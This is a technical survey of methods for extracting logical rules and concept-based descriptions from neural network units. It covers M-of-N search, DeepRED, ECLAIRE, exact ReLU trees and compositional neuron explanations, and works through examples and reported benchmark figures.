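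Many weak inputs can together move a unit's weighted sum as much as one strong input does. An on-off input that is on half the time and has weight w adds w²/4 to the variance of the sum, so one input of weight 1 adds 0.25. A hundred independent inputs of weight 0.1 add 100 × 0.01/4, which is also 0.25.

Now suppose one unit has all 101 inputs and switches on when the sum exceeds its average of 5.5. The rules below are attempts to describe this unit. X₀ is the strong input and X₁ is any one of the weak inputs.

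| Rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| X₁ | 52% |
| X₀ or X₁ | 67% |
| X₀ and X₁ | 70% |
| at least 51 of all 101 inputs | 70% |
| X₀ | 84% |

No M-of-N rule does better than X₀ alone. Adding a weak input makes the rule worse, because an M-of-N rule counts every literal equally. The remaining 16% of errors come from inputs that the best rule leaves out, and these inputs stay out at every value of β. Towell and Shavlik's weighted rules would describe this unit exactly, as "X₀ plus a tenth of the number of weak inputs that are on exceeds 5.5", but only because the weak inputs all have the same weight.

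The number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the search found rules with about 99% fidelity in a larger Fashion-MNIST network where each output unit has 1,024 inputs. The important factor is whether a few inputs dominate the sum. Odense and d'Avila Garcez say they believe the weak inputs are the cause, but they don't report measuring how influence is spread across the third layer's inputs.

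Allowing some error can make a DNF far shorter, though the shorter version may not be an M-of-N rule. Consider a unit that, like the 65-of-128 unit, is on when most of its n equal inputs are on. For 100 inputs, the unit's exact DNF needs at least about 10²⁹ alternatives, by a classic theorem of Quine's cited in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits* (Blais and Tan, 2013). *Approximation by DNF* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2007) proves that 2^(c√n) alternatives, for some constant c, are enough if the rule may be wrong on a fixed share of all input combinations. With c = 1, this would be about 1,000 alternatives for 100 inputs.

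They also proved that this is the best possible, apart from the constant, so the list still grows quickly with fan-in. It may also grow as the permitted error shrinks. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives an upper bound whose exponent is proportional to √n/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error doubles the exponent. The search by Odense and d'Avila Garcez cannot use these shorter, approximate DNFs, because it considers only M-of-N rules and measures the complexity of each by its full, exact DNF.

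### What a single cut-off loses

Cut-offs on the inputs, like weak inputs, can cause error that longer rules cannot remove. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1 on inputs a and b is on when a is greater than b. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, information gain puts both cut-offs at 0.5, and the best M-of-N rules then have a fidelity of 75%. When both inputs are above 0.5, or both are below it, the literals cannot show which is larger.

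Choosing the cut-offs jointly improves fidelity. The rule "a is at least 1/3 and b is below 2/3" reaches 83%, the highest possible with one cut-off per input. Odense acknowledges that the best cut-off for an input can depend on the rest of the rule, but the method does not account for this. Several cut-offs per input would improve fidelity further but add literals. The experiments vary neither the number of cut-offs nor how they are chosen, so they cannot show how much of the third layer's error comes from weak inputs and how much from splitting a range of values in two.

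### Why the final layer looks different

After MNIST, Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted rules from the final layers of two more image networks, one trained on Fashion-MNIST and one on the Olivetti faces (portraits of 40 people). Odense adds three small networks trained on tables of data. The two middle columns give average complexity and fidelity. The last column converts the complexity at β = 0.1 back into a number of literals, using the formula for C(R).

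| Network | Inputs per output unit | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | Literals in DNF at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 0.03, 100% | 0.024, 99.9% | about 70 |
| MNIST | 128 | 0.7, 99.6% | 0.06, 98.7% | about 220 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 0.28, 99.3% | 0.06, 98.8% | about 10¹⁸ |
| Car evaluation | 8 | 0.18, 99.9% | 0.0, 99.7% | 1 |
| DNA promoter | 25 | 0.9, 99.1% | 0.06, 96.4% | about 3 |
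| *E. coli* | 100 | 0.145, 96.8% | 0.06, 96.5% | about 70 |

The MNIST row is the strongest evidence for short rules. A rule with a complexity of 0.7 uses at least about 90 of the 128 inputs, whereas a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to something like a 3-of-9 rule. The small penalty removes most of the inputs and lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point.

Fashion-MNIST has the same complexity score, 0.06, but very different rules. With 1,024 inputs, that score requires a rule with at least about 60 literals, which most readers would find long. The score divides a rule's length by the longest possible length, which makes long rules in wide layers look short, so it is a poor way to compare layers with different fan-in.

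The fidelity figures should also be compared with a baseline. Each output unit stands for one class, so with ten equally common classes the trivial rule "never this class" is right about 90% of the time. With 40 faces it is right 97.5% of the time. The MNIST rules still improve on this baseline considerably, reducing the error from about 10% to 1.3%. But classifying an image takes ten such rules, one per digit, and if their mistakes fall on different images, at least one rule will be wrong on up to 13% of images.

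Odense and d'Avila Garcez contradict themselves about the autoencoder. Their abstract lists autoencoders among the networks whose final layer is highly explainable, but they report in the results that no accurate rules of any complexity could describe it. Odense repeats the negative finding and concludes that the pattern of simple final layers disappeared when the training procedure changed. A simple final layer therefore seems to result from training the whole network on labels, not from the layer's position at the top.

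The choice of variables also matters. In a preliminary test, Odense replaced the inputs to each layer with their principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted combinations of the original inputs. The autoencoder's final layer became much easier to explain, but the final layers of the other two networks became as hard to explain as the autoencoder's had been. The other layers changed little.

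### Using the final-layer rules

The face network has the clearest individual rule. The rule assigns label 32, one of the 40 people, exactly when at least three of {H₇₁, H₁₅₄, ¬H₂₂₈, ¬H₂₃₈, ¬H₂₄₆} hold. Each H is a literal about one of the 256 units in the layer below. The rule matches the network on every image in the dataset, though these include the images used for training.

The rule leaves the five hidden units unexplained. Odense tried to explain them with LIME, which covers parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. In one portrait, LIME marked the base of the neck as important both for the label and for the three literals tested. The area above the right eye mattered for the label but for none of those literals, while parts of the jawline mattered only for the literals. The regions for a single literal also changed from one portrait to another. Odense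 describes these experiments as a proof of concept, and they do not establish what any of the five units represents.

Another test, run for a different purpose, shows how much fidelity depends on the sample. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digit images so that the MNIST network misclassified all of them, then replaced its output layer with extracted rules. The rules classified 376 of the images correctly, which they take as a hint that rules may resist such attacks. But since the network had misclassified every image, rules that nearly always match it on ordinary images disagreed with it on at least 37.6% of these. Shorter rules classified fewer altered images correctly, and Odense found only a small benefit on the face network.

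The later paper *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) is about how a network can encode a set of logical statements in theory, not about explaining individual layers. *ERIC*, by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), is closer to the layerwise experiments. They approximate the feature maps of a convolutional network with a logic program, whose accuracy tracks that of the original network with some loss. They also report that the maps their rules pick out in the last convolutional layer respond to sets of similar images, dividing a class into recognisable subclasses. This is more encouraging than the results for hidden layers on MNIST, but they describe their assessment of these rules as preliminary and qualitative.

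## Chaining rules through many layers

A decompositional method explains a deep unit in terms of the network's inputs by replacing each literal in the unit's rule with the rule for the hidden unit that literal refers to, and repeating until only inputs remain. This step, called substitution, makes the rules longer and combines their errors.

### How substitution multiplies alternatives

Suppose every unit follows a 3-of-5 rule, which in DNF has 10 alternatives of 3 literals each. One alternative for a second-layer unit might be "A and B and C", where the letters stand for first-layer units. Each of these units can switch on in 10 ways, so this alternative expands into 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 alternatives of 9 literals each. The second-layer unit has 10 alternatives like this one, so its full expansion has 10,000.

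Each of the 10,000 rules has 9 literals, and each literal has 10 alternatives, so a third layer multiplies the number of rules by 10⁹. Negated literals increase the number just as fast, because "fewer than 3 of 5 are on" means "at least 3 of 5 are off", which also has 10 alternatives.

| Layer of the unit | Alternatives in DNF | Literals in each | Inputs, if units share none | Separate 3-of-5 rules |
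|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 9 | 25 | 6 |
| 3 | 10¹³ | 27 | 125 | 31 |
| 4 | 10⁴⁰ | 81 | 625 | 156 |

These counts are for rules that have not been simplified. If no two units share an input, simplification cannot shorten the list, because every alternative is minimal and different from the rest. If all the first-layer units receive the same five on-off inputs, no rule needs more than 16 alternatives, so nearly all of the 10¹³ are redundant or contradictory. Real networks fall between these two cases, but a program that simplifies only at the end must still build the long list first.

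The last column shows that the growth comes from writing all the rules as one flat DNF. 31 separate short rules describe the third-layer unit exactly, but a reader then has to follow 30 intermediate units.

### How errors build up

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested each layer's rules separately, so their fidelity figures don't include the errors that pass from lower layers to higher ones when rules are substituted. A substituted rule is guaranteed to be right only on inputs where all the rules that went into it are right. If each of the 31 rules is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the final rule could be wrong on up to 31%.

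Many of these errors have no effect. One wrong literal changes the result of a 3-of-5 rule only if exactly two of the other four are true. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is on half the time, no units share inputs, and each rule errs at random 1% of the time. The substituted rule is then wrong on about 2.8% of inputs after two layers, 5.9% after three and 10.6% after four. Correlated inputs and errors would change these figures, so the fidelity of a chain has to be measured from end to end.

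### CRED and DeepRED

CRED (Sato and Tsukimoto, 2001) uses decision trees to find rules in networks with one hidden layer. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an activation is above 0.5, and the tests along each path are joined by "and" to form a rule. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) describes the procedure with a small example.

1. Learn a tree that predicts the network's output from its hidden activations. One path might give the rule "if h₂ is above 0.5 and h₁ is at most 0.6, the class is 1".
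2. For each condition in this rule, learn another tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether the condition holds. In the example, the tree for "h₂ is above 0.5" has three such paths.
3. Substitute the second set of rules into the first. If the condition on h₁ has two paths, the merged rule has 3 × 2 = 6 alternatives.

The trees choose their own cut-offs, so a hidden unit can have several. This avoids the loss from a single cut-off, but CRED explains conditions such as "h₂ is above 0.5" rather than the unit as a whole. It does not explain units that no tree uses. *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks* (González, 2017) describes the result as one explanation of the network, relevant to its training data, and not an account of its general behaviour.

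DeepRED extends CRED to any number of hidden layers. For each class, it works down from the output layer by layer. At each step, it collects the distinct conditions in one layer's rules and learns a tree to predict each condition from the layer below. It then merges the rules layer by layer, starting at the output. After each merge, it deletes repeated conditions and impossible rules, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. An optional first step removes inputs as long as the network's accuracy doesn't fall by more than a set amount.

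Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five small networks. The one with the most inputs took 784 pixels, had hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, and was trained on 12,056 examples to distinguish the digit 1 from other digits. The widest had hidden layers of 40 and 30 units. Each run was limited to 24 hours and 10,000 MB of memory.

Of 141 runs, 65 failed, 54 of them because they ran out of memory. This usually happened during merging, when the first two layers had many rules. On the digit network, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and none could finish without removing inputs first.

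DeepRED did best on a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand, with five hidden layers, to compute whether an odd number of eight inputs are on. Using 150 of the 256 input combinations, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly. A tree trained only on the network's outputs never did better than chance on combinations it had not seen. According to González, DeepRED's intermediate rules also recovered the network's hidden features exactly.

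This network was unusually easy because each unit had at most two incoming connections. Even so, the final rule set had 128 rules of 8 literals each, 1,024 in total, which is the shortest possible DNF for this function. Seven nested rules of four literals each, of the form "A and not B, or B and not A", would express the same function. DeepRED had found the structure that makes this shorter version possible, but merging removed it from the final rules.

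Results on trained networks were mixed. DeepRED produced much shorter rules than the black-box tree on one artificial problem, but the tree was shorter and more accurate on another. More training data did not reliably help DeepRED and often lowered its fidelity.

González found that DeepRED often produces too many intermediate rules to give a clear picture of the hidden units. She limited the number of cut-offs per unit and pruned the rules after every substitution, partly to stop errors from spreading. She also retrained networks to have fewer connections and to push activations towards their extremes. In tests on networks that had learned known logical formulas, both kinds of retraining made rules easier to extract. However, the rules then describe the retrained network, whose internal workings may differ from the original's.

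### REM-D and ECLAIRE

REM-D makes two practical changes to DeepRED. It uses a newer tree learner, C5.0, and it saves memory by substituting each set of rules as soon as the set is extracted. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) explain in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* that REM-D's running time is still exponential, because the method must combine the alternatives for each condition with those for every other condition in the rule.

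Their own method, ECLAIRE, avoids these combinations.

1. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the network's final answer directly from that layer's activations.
2. For each of these rules, record which training examples satisfy all its conditions.
3. Learn a tree that predicts this record from the network's inputs, and keep the paths that lead to "yes".
4. Pool the resulting rules from all layers and let them vote on the class.

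Suppose a rule has three conditions, each with 10 alternatives in terms of the inputs. REM-D would combine them into 1,000 alternatives, whereas ECLAIRE learns a single tree for all three conditions. Each of ECLAIRE's final rules depends on only two rounds of approximation, however deep the network is. With C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, the width of the widest layer and the cube of the number of training examples.

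Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on a laptop, with a six-hour limit per experiment. Their version of DeepRED also used C5.0. The table shows averages over five splits of the data, with hidden layer sizes in brackets.

| Dataset and network | Method | Fidelity | Rules | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer receptor status (128, 16) | DeepRED | 92.3% | 4,141 | 329 s | 13.3 GB |
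| | REM-D | 92.3% | 1,573 | 155 s | 7.3 GB |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.7% | 48 | 61 s | 9.5 GB |
| MAGIC, gamma rays (64, 32, 16) | DeepRED | 81.0% | 5,143 | 708 s | 11.7 GB |
| | REM-D | 81.1% | 3,617 | 356 s | 8.5 GB |
| | ECLAIRE | 87.4% | 396 | 58 s | 1.3 GB |
| MiniBooNE, particle physics (128, 64, 32, 16, 8) | DeepRED | 86.4% | 263 | 3,983 s | 22.4 GB |
| | REM-D | 87.3% | 1,183 | 2,981 s | 20.0 GB |
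| | ECLAIRE | 94.6% | 1,485 | 2,931 s | 3.6 GB |
| Letters, 26 classes (128, 64) | DeepRED | 4.1% | 16,203 | 2,849 s | 46.1 GB |
| | REM-D | 4.0% | 13,144 | 1,577 s | 37.9 GB |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 1,219 | 473 s | 2.8 GB |

On MiniBooNE, the largest dataset with 130,065 training examples, ECLAIRE took almost the same time as REM-D, so the claim that it uses "orders of magnitude" fewer resources does not hold for every task. The comparison favors the older methods, though, because they finished in time only with heavy pruning, which also lowered their fidelity.

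On MAGIC, REM-D's rule counts had a standard deviation of 6,748, nearly twice their average, compared with 75 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute REM-D's wide variation to substitution, which multiplies small differences between trees learned from different data.

All three methods did poorly on Letters, where the network itself was 95% accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that with 26 classes, too few examples satisfy each hidden-layer rule for ECLAIRE to learn a good tree for it.

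A C5.0 tree trained only on the network's outputs reached 94.1% fidelity on MiniBooNE with 151 rules in 87 seconds. On Letters, its fidelity was 60.3%, higher than ECLAIRE's. ECLAIRE had a large advantage only on an artificial XOR task, where it reached 91.4% against the tree's 53%. The class in that task depends on whether exactly one of two inputs rounds to 1, and the other eight inputs are irrelevant. Using the hidden layers helped greatly with this pattern, which tree learners struggle to find, but helped little elsewhere.

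ECLAIRE's final rules contain only conditions on the network's inputs. Its trees explain combinations of conditions on hidden units, never a single unit, and the final rules don't show how one layer builds on another. ECLAIRE therefore uses the hidden units but produces the same kind of explanation as a black-box method.

### Exact trees for ReLU networks

ReLU networks can be converted exactly into rules. A ReLU unit outputs either 0 or its weighted sum, so once we know which hidden units are on, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula in the inputs. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) use this fact in an algorithm called EC-DT. It builds a tree that tests whether each hidden unit's weighted sum is above zero, one unit at a time, from the first layer upwards.

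A network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and output h₁ + h₂ computes whether exactly one of two on-off inputs is on. The corresponding decision tree tests whether x₁ is greater than x₂, then whether x₂ is greater than x₁. These cannot both be true, so only three of the four end points, or leaves, can be reached. Their outputs are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and 0.

Converting a network with H hidden units into a tree can produce up to 2ᴴ leaves, one for each on-off pattern of the units. That is 1,024 leaves for 10 units and 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128, though many patterns are impossible or never occur in the data. Nguyen and colleagues converted networks with two hidden layers of five units for 16 public datasets. After pruning, the trees had between about 10 and 81 leaves on average and exactly the same accuracy as the networks.

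The rules were still long. On one task, deciding from a pixel's red (R), green (G) and blue (B) values whether it shows human skin, the exact trees had 29 leaves on average, with 11 inequalities each. A typical inequality was −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23. C5.0 trees trained on the network's outputs had simpler rules, such as "B is above 92, G is at most 157 and R is above 231", but averaged 86.8% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the network and the exact trees.

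Deep C-Net, a second method in the same paper, combines exact conversion of the lower layers with a learned tree for the last hidden layer. On the skin task, it reduced the average to about 8 leaves with 5 inequalities each, but its accuracy was also 86.8%.

An exact rule can still be long, because its inequalities repeat the network's arithmetic. A first-layer unit's inequality uses only that unit's own weights and bias. A second-layer unit has a different inequality for each on-off pattern in the first layer, so it has up to 32 if the first layer has five units. EC-DT therefore describes hidden units precisely in terms of the inputs, but every unit above the first layer needs more than one description.

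### Keeping the rules for each layer

Another way to avoid the growth is never to merge the rules. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, learn trees layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but store each rule as a separate line of a logic program. A program called a solver then works out which conclusions follow from a given input. They state that the logic program's size is proportional to the network's.

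Their small demonstration uses a network with two on-off inputs, hidden layers of four and two units, and an output that is 1 when exactly one input is on. The program extracted from it has six rules, which depend on only one unit in each hidden layer.

- The output is 0 if the second-layer unit is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
- The second-layer unit is at most −0.372 if the first-layer unit is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
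- The first-layer unit is at most 0.223 if both inputs are off, and above 0.746 if both are on.

The first-layer unit counts active inputs, with low, middle and high activations for zero, one and two. The second-layer unit detects whether the inputs are equal. A single cut-off would have hidden the first unit's role, and a merged rule would have hidden the roles of both units. The other four hidden units are not explained because the program doesn't use them.

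The larger tests used artificial data with 1,000 examples and 10 inputs. On the XOR task from the ECLAIRE experiments, the best program was 94% accurate and the network 96.3%. On a harder version, in which three inputs determine the class, the program was 83.4% accurate and the network 91.9%. Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing these accuracies, but two classifiers can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many inputs.

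The XOR networks had only one hidden layer, with up to 128 units, so these results do not show how well separate rules work in a deep network. Errors can still build up across layers, since each conclusion depends on the rules below it.

The rules did help identify unnecessary units. Trieu and Son scored each hidden unit by multiplying how many times it appears in the rules' conclusions by how many times it appears in their conditions. A few units accounted for most of the total score. They then trained a network with only 10 hidden units on the harder task, and its accuracy was 92.1%, slightly higher than with 128. They concede that a program proportional in size to the network may be hard to read, and see it mainly as something for software to analyse.

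### Explaining one chosen layer

*NEUROLOGIC* handles a much larger network by leaving out the connections between layers. It chooses one layer and finds the units that best separate each class from the others. For each unit, it picks the cut-off with the highest "purity", which is the share of the class's examples at or above the cut-off plus the share of other examples below it. A purity of 2 means perfect separation. The on-off patterns of the best units on a class's examples form a DNF, which a decision tree then shortens. A separate step links the units or rules to the input.

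On MAGIC, the method produced 6 rules with 90.8% fidelity in 17 seconds. In the same tests, ECLAIRE produced 392 rules with 87.4% fidelity in 240 seconds. The paper reports an average rule length of 3.6 literals for the method and 1,513 for ECLAIRE. The ECLAIRE figure appears to be the total for all its rules, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report about 3.8 literals per rule. The method therefore reduces the number of rules but not their length.

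The largest test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, adapted to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. It is far larger than the other networks in this section but small for a current language model. The method started from the 15 best units for each emotion. Rules for the sixth layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the model itself, while rules for the first layer were 38.92% accurate. After shortening, there were 114 sixth-layer rules, with four to six literals on average.

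The sixth layer is the last before the model's final classification step, so its activations should already separate the emotions well. Accurate rules for this layer show that a few of its units carry enough information to choose a label. They do not explain how the five layers below produce those activations. Explaining that would require substituting rules layer by layer, which makes them longer.

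To connect the rules to words, the researchers hid keywords in tweets and recorded when hiding a word made a rule stop holding. For the main sadness rule, the first two layers responded mostly to common words such as "the" and "of", and the last two mostly to words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". The top ten words gave an F1 score of 0.499 for detecting sadness, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

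Each rule combines several units, and the keyword test recorded when a whole rule stopped holding. The keywords therefore describe groups of units, and the individual units in DistilBERT still have no explanation of their own.

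## Describing a unit with named concepts

A reader learns little from even a short, exact rule if its literals refer to pixels. The same pixel can be bright because of snow, a shirt or a lamp, and moving the picture one pixel to the left changes which literals are true without changing what the picture shows. Language models have a similar problem because they take in text as tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. A reader can look up which word or piece token 2,048 stands for, but a property such as past tense is spread over many tokens.

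Concept methods describe a unit with properties that people have already named, such as "water", "wheel" or "past tense". They need a probing dataset, a set of examples labelled with these concepts. The method runs the examples through the network and looks for a concept that is present where the unit is active and absent elsewhere. The search does not use the unit's weights, so neither fan-in nor depth makes it longer. The resulting description shows which labels coincide with the unit's activation on the examples tested, but not how the unit computes that activation from the layer below.

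### Matching each unit to one concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this idea into a measurement for convolutional image networks. They merged five labelled image collections into one called Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". In this line of work, a "unit" is a whole feature map, whose activation varies across the image.

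1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that have that label.
5. Give the unit the label of the best match, if the match is good enough.

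The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. Suppose a unit is active on 50 pixels and "water" covers 80, with 20 pixels in both areas. Together the two areas cover 50 + 80 − 20 = 110 pixels, so the IoU is 20/110, or about 0.18. The score falls if the unit is active outside water or inactive on part of the water.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it when only 8% of each overlaps. It is still far above chance, because two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. A different cut-off changes the number of detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stays stable. The activation threshold also limits the score. A unit active on 0.5% of all pixels cannot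 score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if the unit is active only inside that concept.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image network, trained here to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, people agreed on a meaning for 194 of 256 units. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units and a label written by a person for 91%. In the first layer, people agreed on a meaning for 57 of 96 units, and the acceptance rates were 37% and 82%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to. Colours and textures dominated the labels in those layers, and objects and parts became more common in later ones.

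In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. A network can classify images as well from the mixtures as from the original units, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching variable fell by 80%. Named concepts therefore line up with individual units more often than with arbitrary directions. Widening the layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more distinct concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added no significant number.

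### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single label can be too narrow or too broad, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for logical formulas over concepts. One of their units responds to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The table continues the invented example above to show how such a formula can describe a unit better than a single label. In this example, no pixel is both "water" and "river".

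| Formula | Pixels covered | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 80 | 20 | 0.18 |
| river | 40 | 10 | 0.13 |
| water OR river | 120 | 30 | 0.21 |
| water AND NOT blue | 35 | 19 | 0.29 |
| (water AND NOT blue) OR river | 75 | 29 | 0.30 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 50 | 28 | 0.39 |

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. This method keeps a fixed number of the best formulas found so far, extends each with every concept and operator, and again keeps only the best. In the example, a beam of one keeps "water", then "water AND NOT blue", and ends at 0.30. It discards "water OR river", which would have led to 0.39. A beam of two keeps that formula and finds the best answer. Mu and Andreas use a beam of ten.

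They applied the method to the 512 units of the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 with one concept per unit, as in Network Dissection, to 0.099 with up to ten. Allowing more than ten added little. One unit was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raised this to 0.12 and a ten-concept formula to 0.17, and these longer formulas showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

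Some increase was to be expected, because a search that allows up to ten concepts can still choose a formula with one. The final IoU of 0.099 is also low. If the active area and the formula's area were the same size, 18% of each would overlap the other. Mu and Andreas accept that much of the units' behaviour remains unexplained, and suggest that the activations may be noisy or that Broden may lack the relevant concepts.

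They also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as several kinds of tower, and 10 detected a special case of a labelled concept. The other 28 had formulas whose words look unrelated. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. For such units, the formula only hints at the meaning, and a person has to look at the pictures to find it.

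Longer formulas also separated units that had shared a label. With one concept per unit, 15 units were labelled "pool table". At length three, 97% of the formulas each applied to only one unit. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialisation, but with billions of formulas available for 512 units, even small or accidental differences between units would produce different formulas.

### What the formulas showed in a language task

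Mu and Andreas also studied a network for natural language inference. The network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it or doing neither. The concepts were common words and parts of speech, marked separately for each sentence, and four levels of word overlap between the sentences. An extra operator let a formula include the five words closest in meaning to a given word. A unit counted as active when its output was above zero.

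Many units followed shallow rules. One was active mainly when the premise contained "man" and the hypothesis did not, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". Others responded to verbs such as "sleeping" in the hypothesis, or to high word overlap. Researchers had already found that such cues can be used to predict the labels in this dataset without real reasoning, and the formulas showed which units responded to them.

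IoU is a less reliable guide here than in the image network. The highest score among the examples Mu and Andreas print is 0.586, for a unit whose role they call unclear. Its formula holds when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which is true of almost any pair of sentences. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of examples on which the unit is active, so it scores 0.59 for any unit active on 59% of examples, whatever that unit detects. The 0.5% threshold prevents this in the image experiments.

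The image network's predictions were more accurate on inputs that activated well-explained units (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy), but the language network's were less accurate (−0.60). Mu and Andreas attribute this to how well the available concepts suit each task. Objects are relevant to recognising a scene, but a unit that a few words can describe is probably too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

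### Editing inputs to fit a formula

A formula that matches a unit on existing examples should also help predict the effect of changing an input. Mu and Andreas tested this by choosing a unit strongly connected to an output class and editing an input so that the unit's formula became true or false. The unit for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did the predictions of several other networks trained on the same data. Another unit, which supports "clean room", also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had examined.

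The same kind of edit worked on the language network. One of its units is active when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and this activity makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction". Given a premise about three women preparing a meal and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", the network correctly answered "entailment". When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", it answered "contradiction", although the right answer was now "neutral".

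These edits are better evidence than a match on existing data, because the formula predicted something new. But they are selected examples and do not isolate the unit. Blue water changes the activations of many units, so the new answer shows that the network as a whole is sensitive to the concept. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof that the unit causes the behaviour. Some edits were also fragile. The igloo edit worked reliably unless the igloo was very small, but a similar edit that turned a street into a fire escape was less reliable.

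### Searching for the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula, so low scores may be partly due to the search. Broden has 1,198 usable concepts in a standard setting. There are 1,198 × 1,197 × 1,196 ways to choose three different concepts in order and 3 × 3 ways to join them with AND, OR or AND NOT, which gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ formulas. A beam search with a beam of five computes the IoU of about 54,000 of them. There are about 10³⁵ formulas of ten concepts. The search space grows exponentially with the length of the formula, as the search for input combinations did with fan-in, but here the researcher sets the length.

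*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025, revised 2026) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that it could reach when extended. It explores the most promising partial formulas first and discards any whose upper limit is below a score that another is certain to reach. When no remaining partial formula could lead to a better formula than the best one found, that one must be optimal.

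The limits are tight where each pixel has only one label, since the effect of AND, OR and AND NOT then follows from simple counts. Where labels overlap, the counts don't give the size of the overlap, so the limits are looser and the algorithm has to explore more formulas. On a dataset of 847 concepts without overlaps, it took about 90 seconds per unit. On Broden, with 1,198 overlapping concepts, it took 5,768 seconds, about 64 times as long, although there are less than three times as many possible formulas.

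La Rosa and Gilpin compared the optimal formulas with those from beam search in three networks trained to recognise scenes. They used Broden as the probing dataset and allowed at most three concepts per formula. The mean IoU in the table covers only the units for which the two searches gave different formulas.

| Network | Beam-search formulas that were not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
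|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Better search improved the fit by only about 0.0004 on average across all units in ResNet-18, including those whose formula stayed the same. By comparison, allowing ten concepts instead of one raised the mean by 0.040 in the earlier study. The low scores at length three must therefore have other causes, such as the short formulas, the missing concepts, the single activation threshold, or units that don't respond to anything people have a name for.

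The optimal search changed the meaning of some descriptions. For one unit, beam search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045, while the optimal search found "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. The first formula suggests that the unit responds to two unrelated things, and the second suggests that it responds to dining furniture. When two formulas have nearly the same score, the score gives little reason to believe one over the other.

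Two formulas can even have the same IoU. For another unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to mean that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so this is untested. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without that implication. Searching the same images can't settle which formula describes the unit correctly, because the two differ only on images that the dataset lacks.

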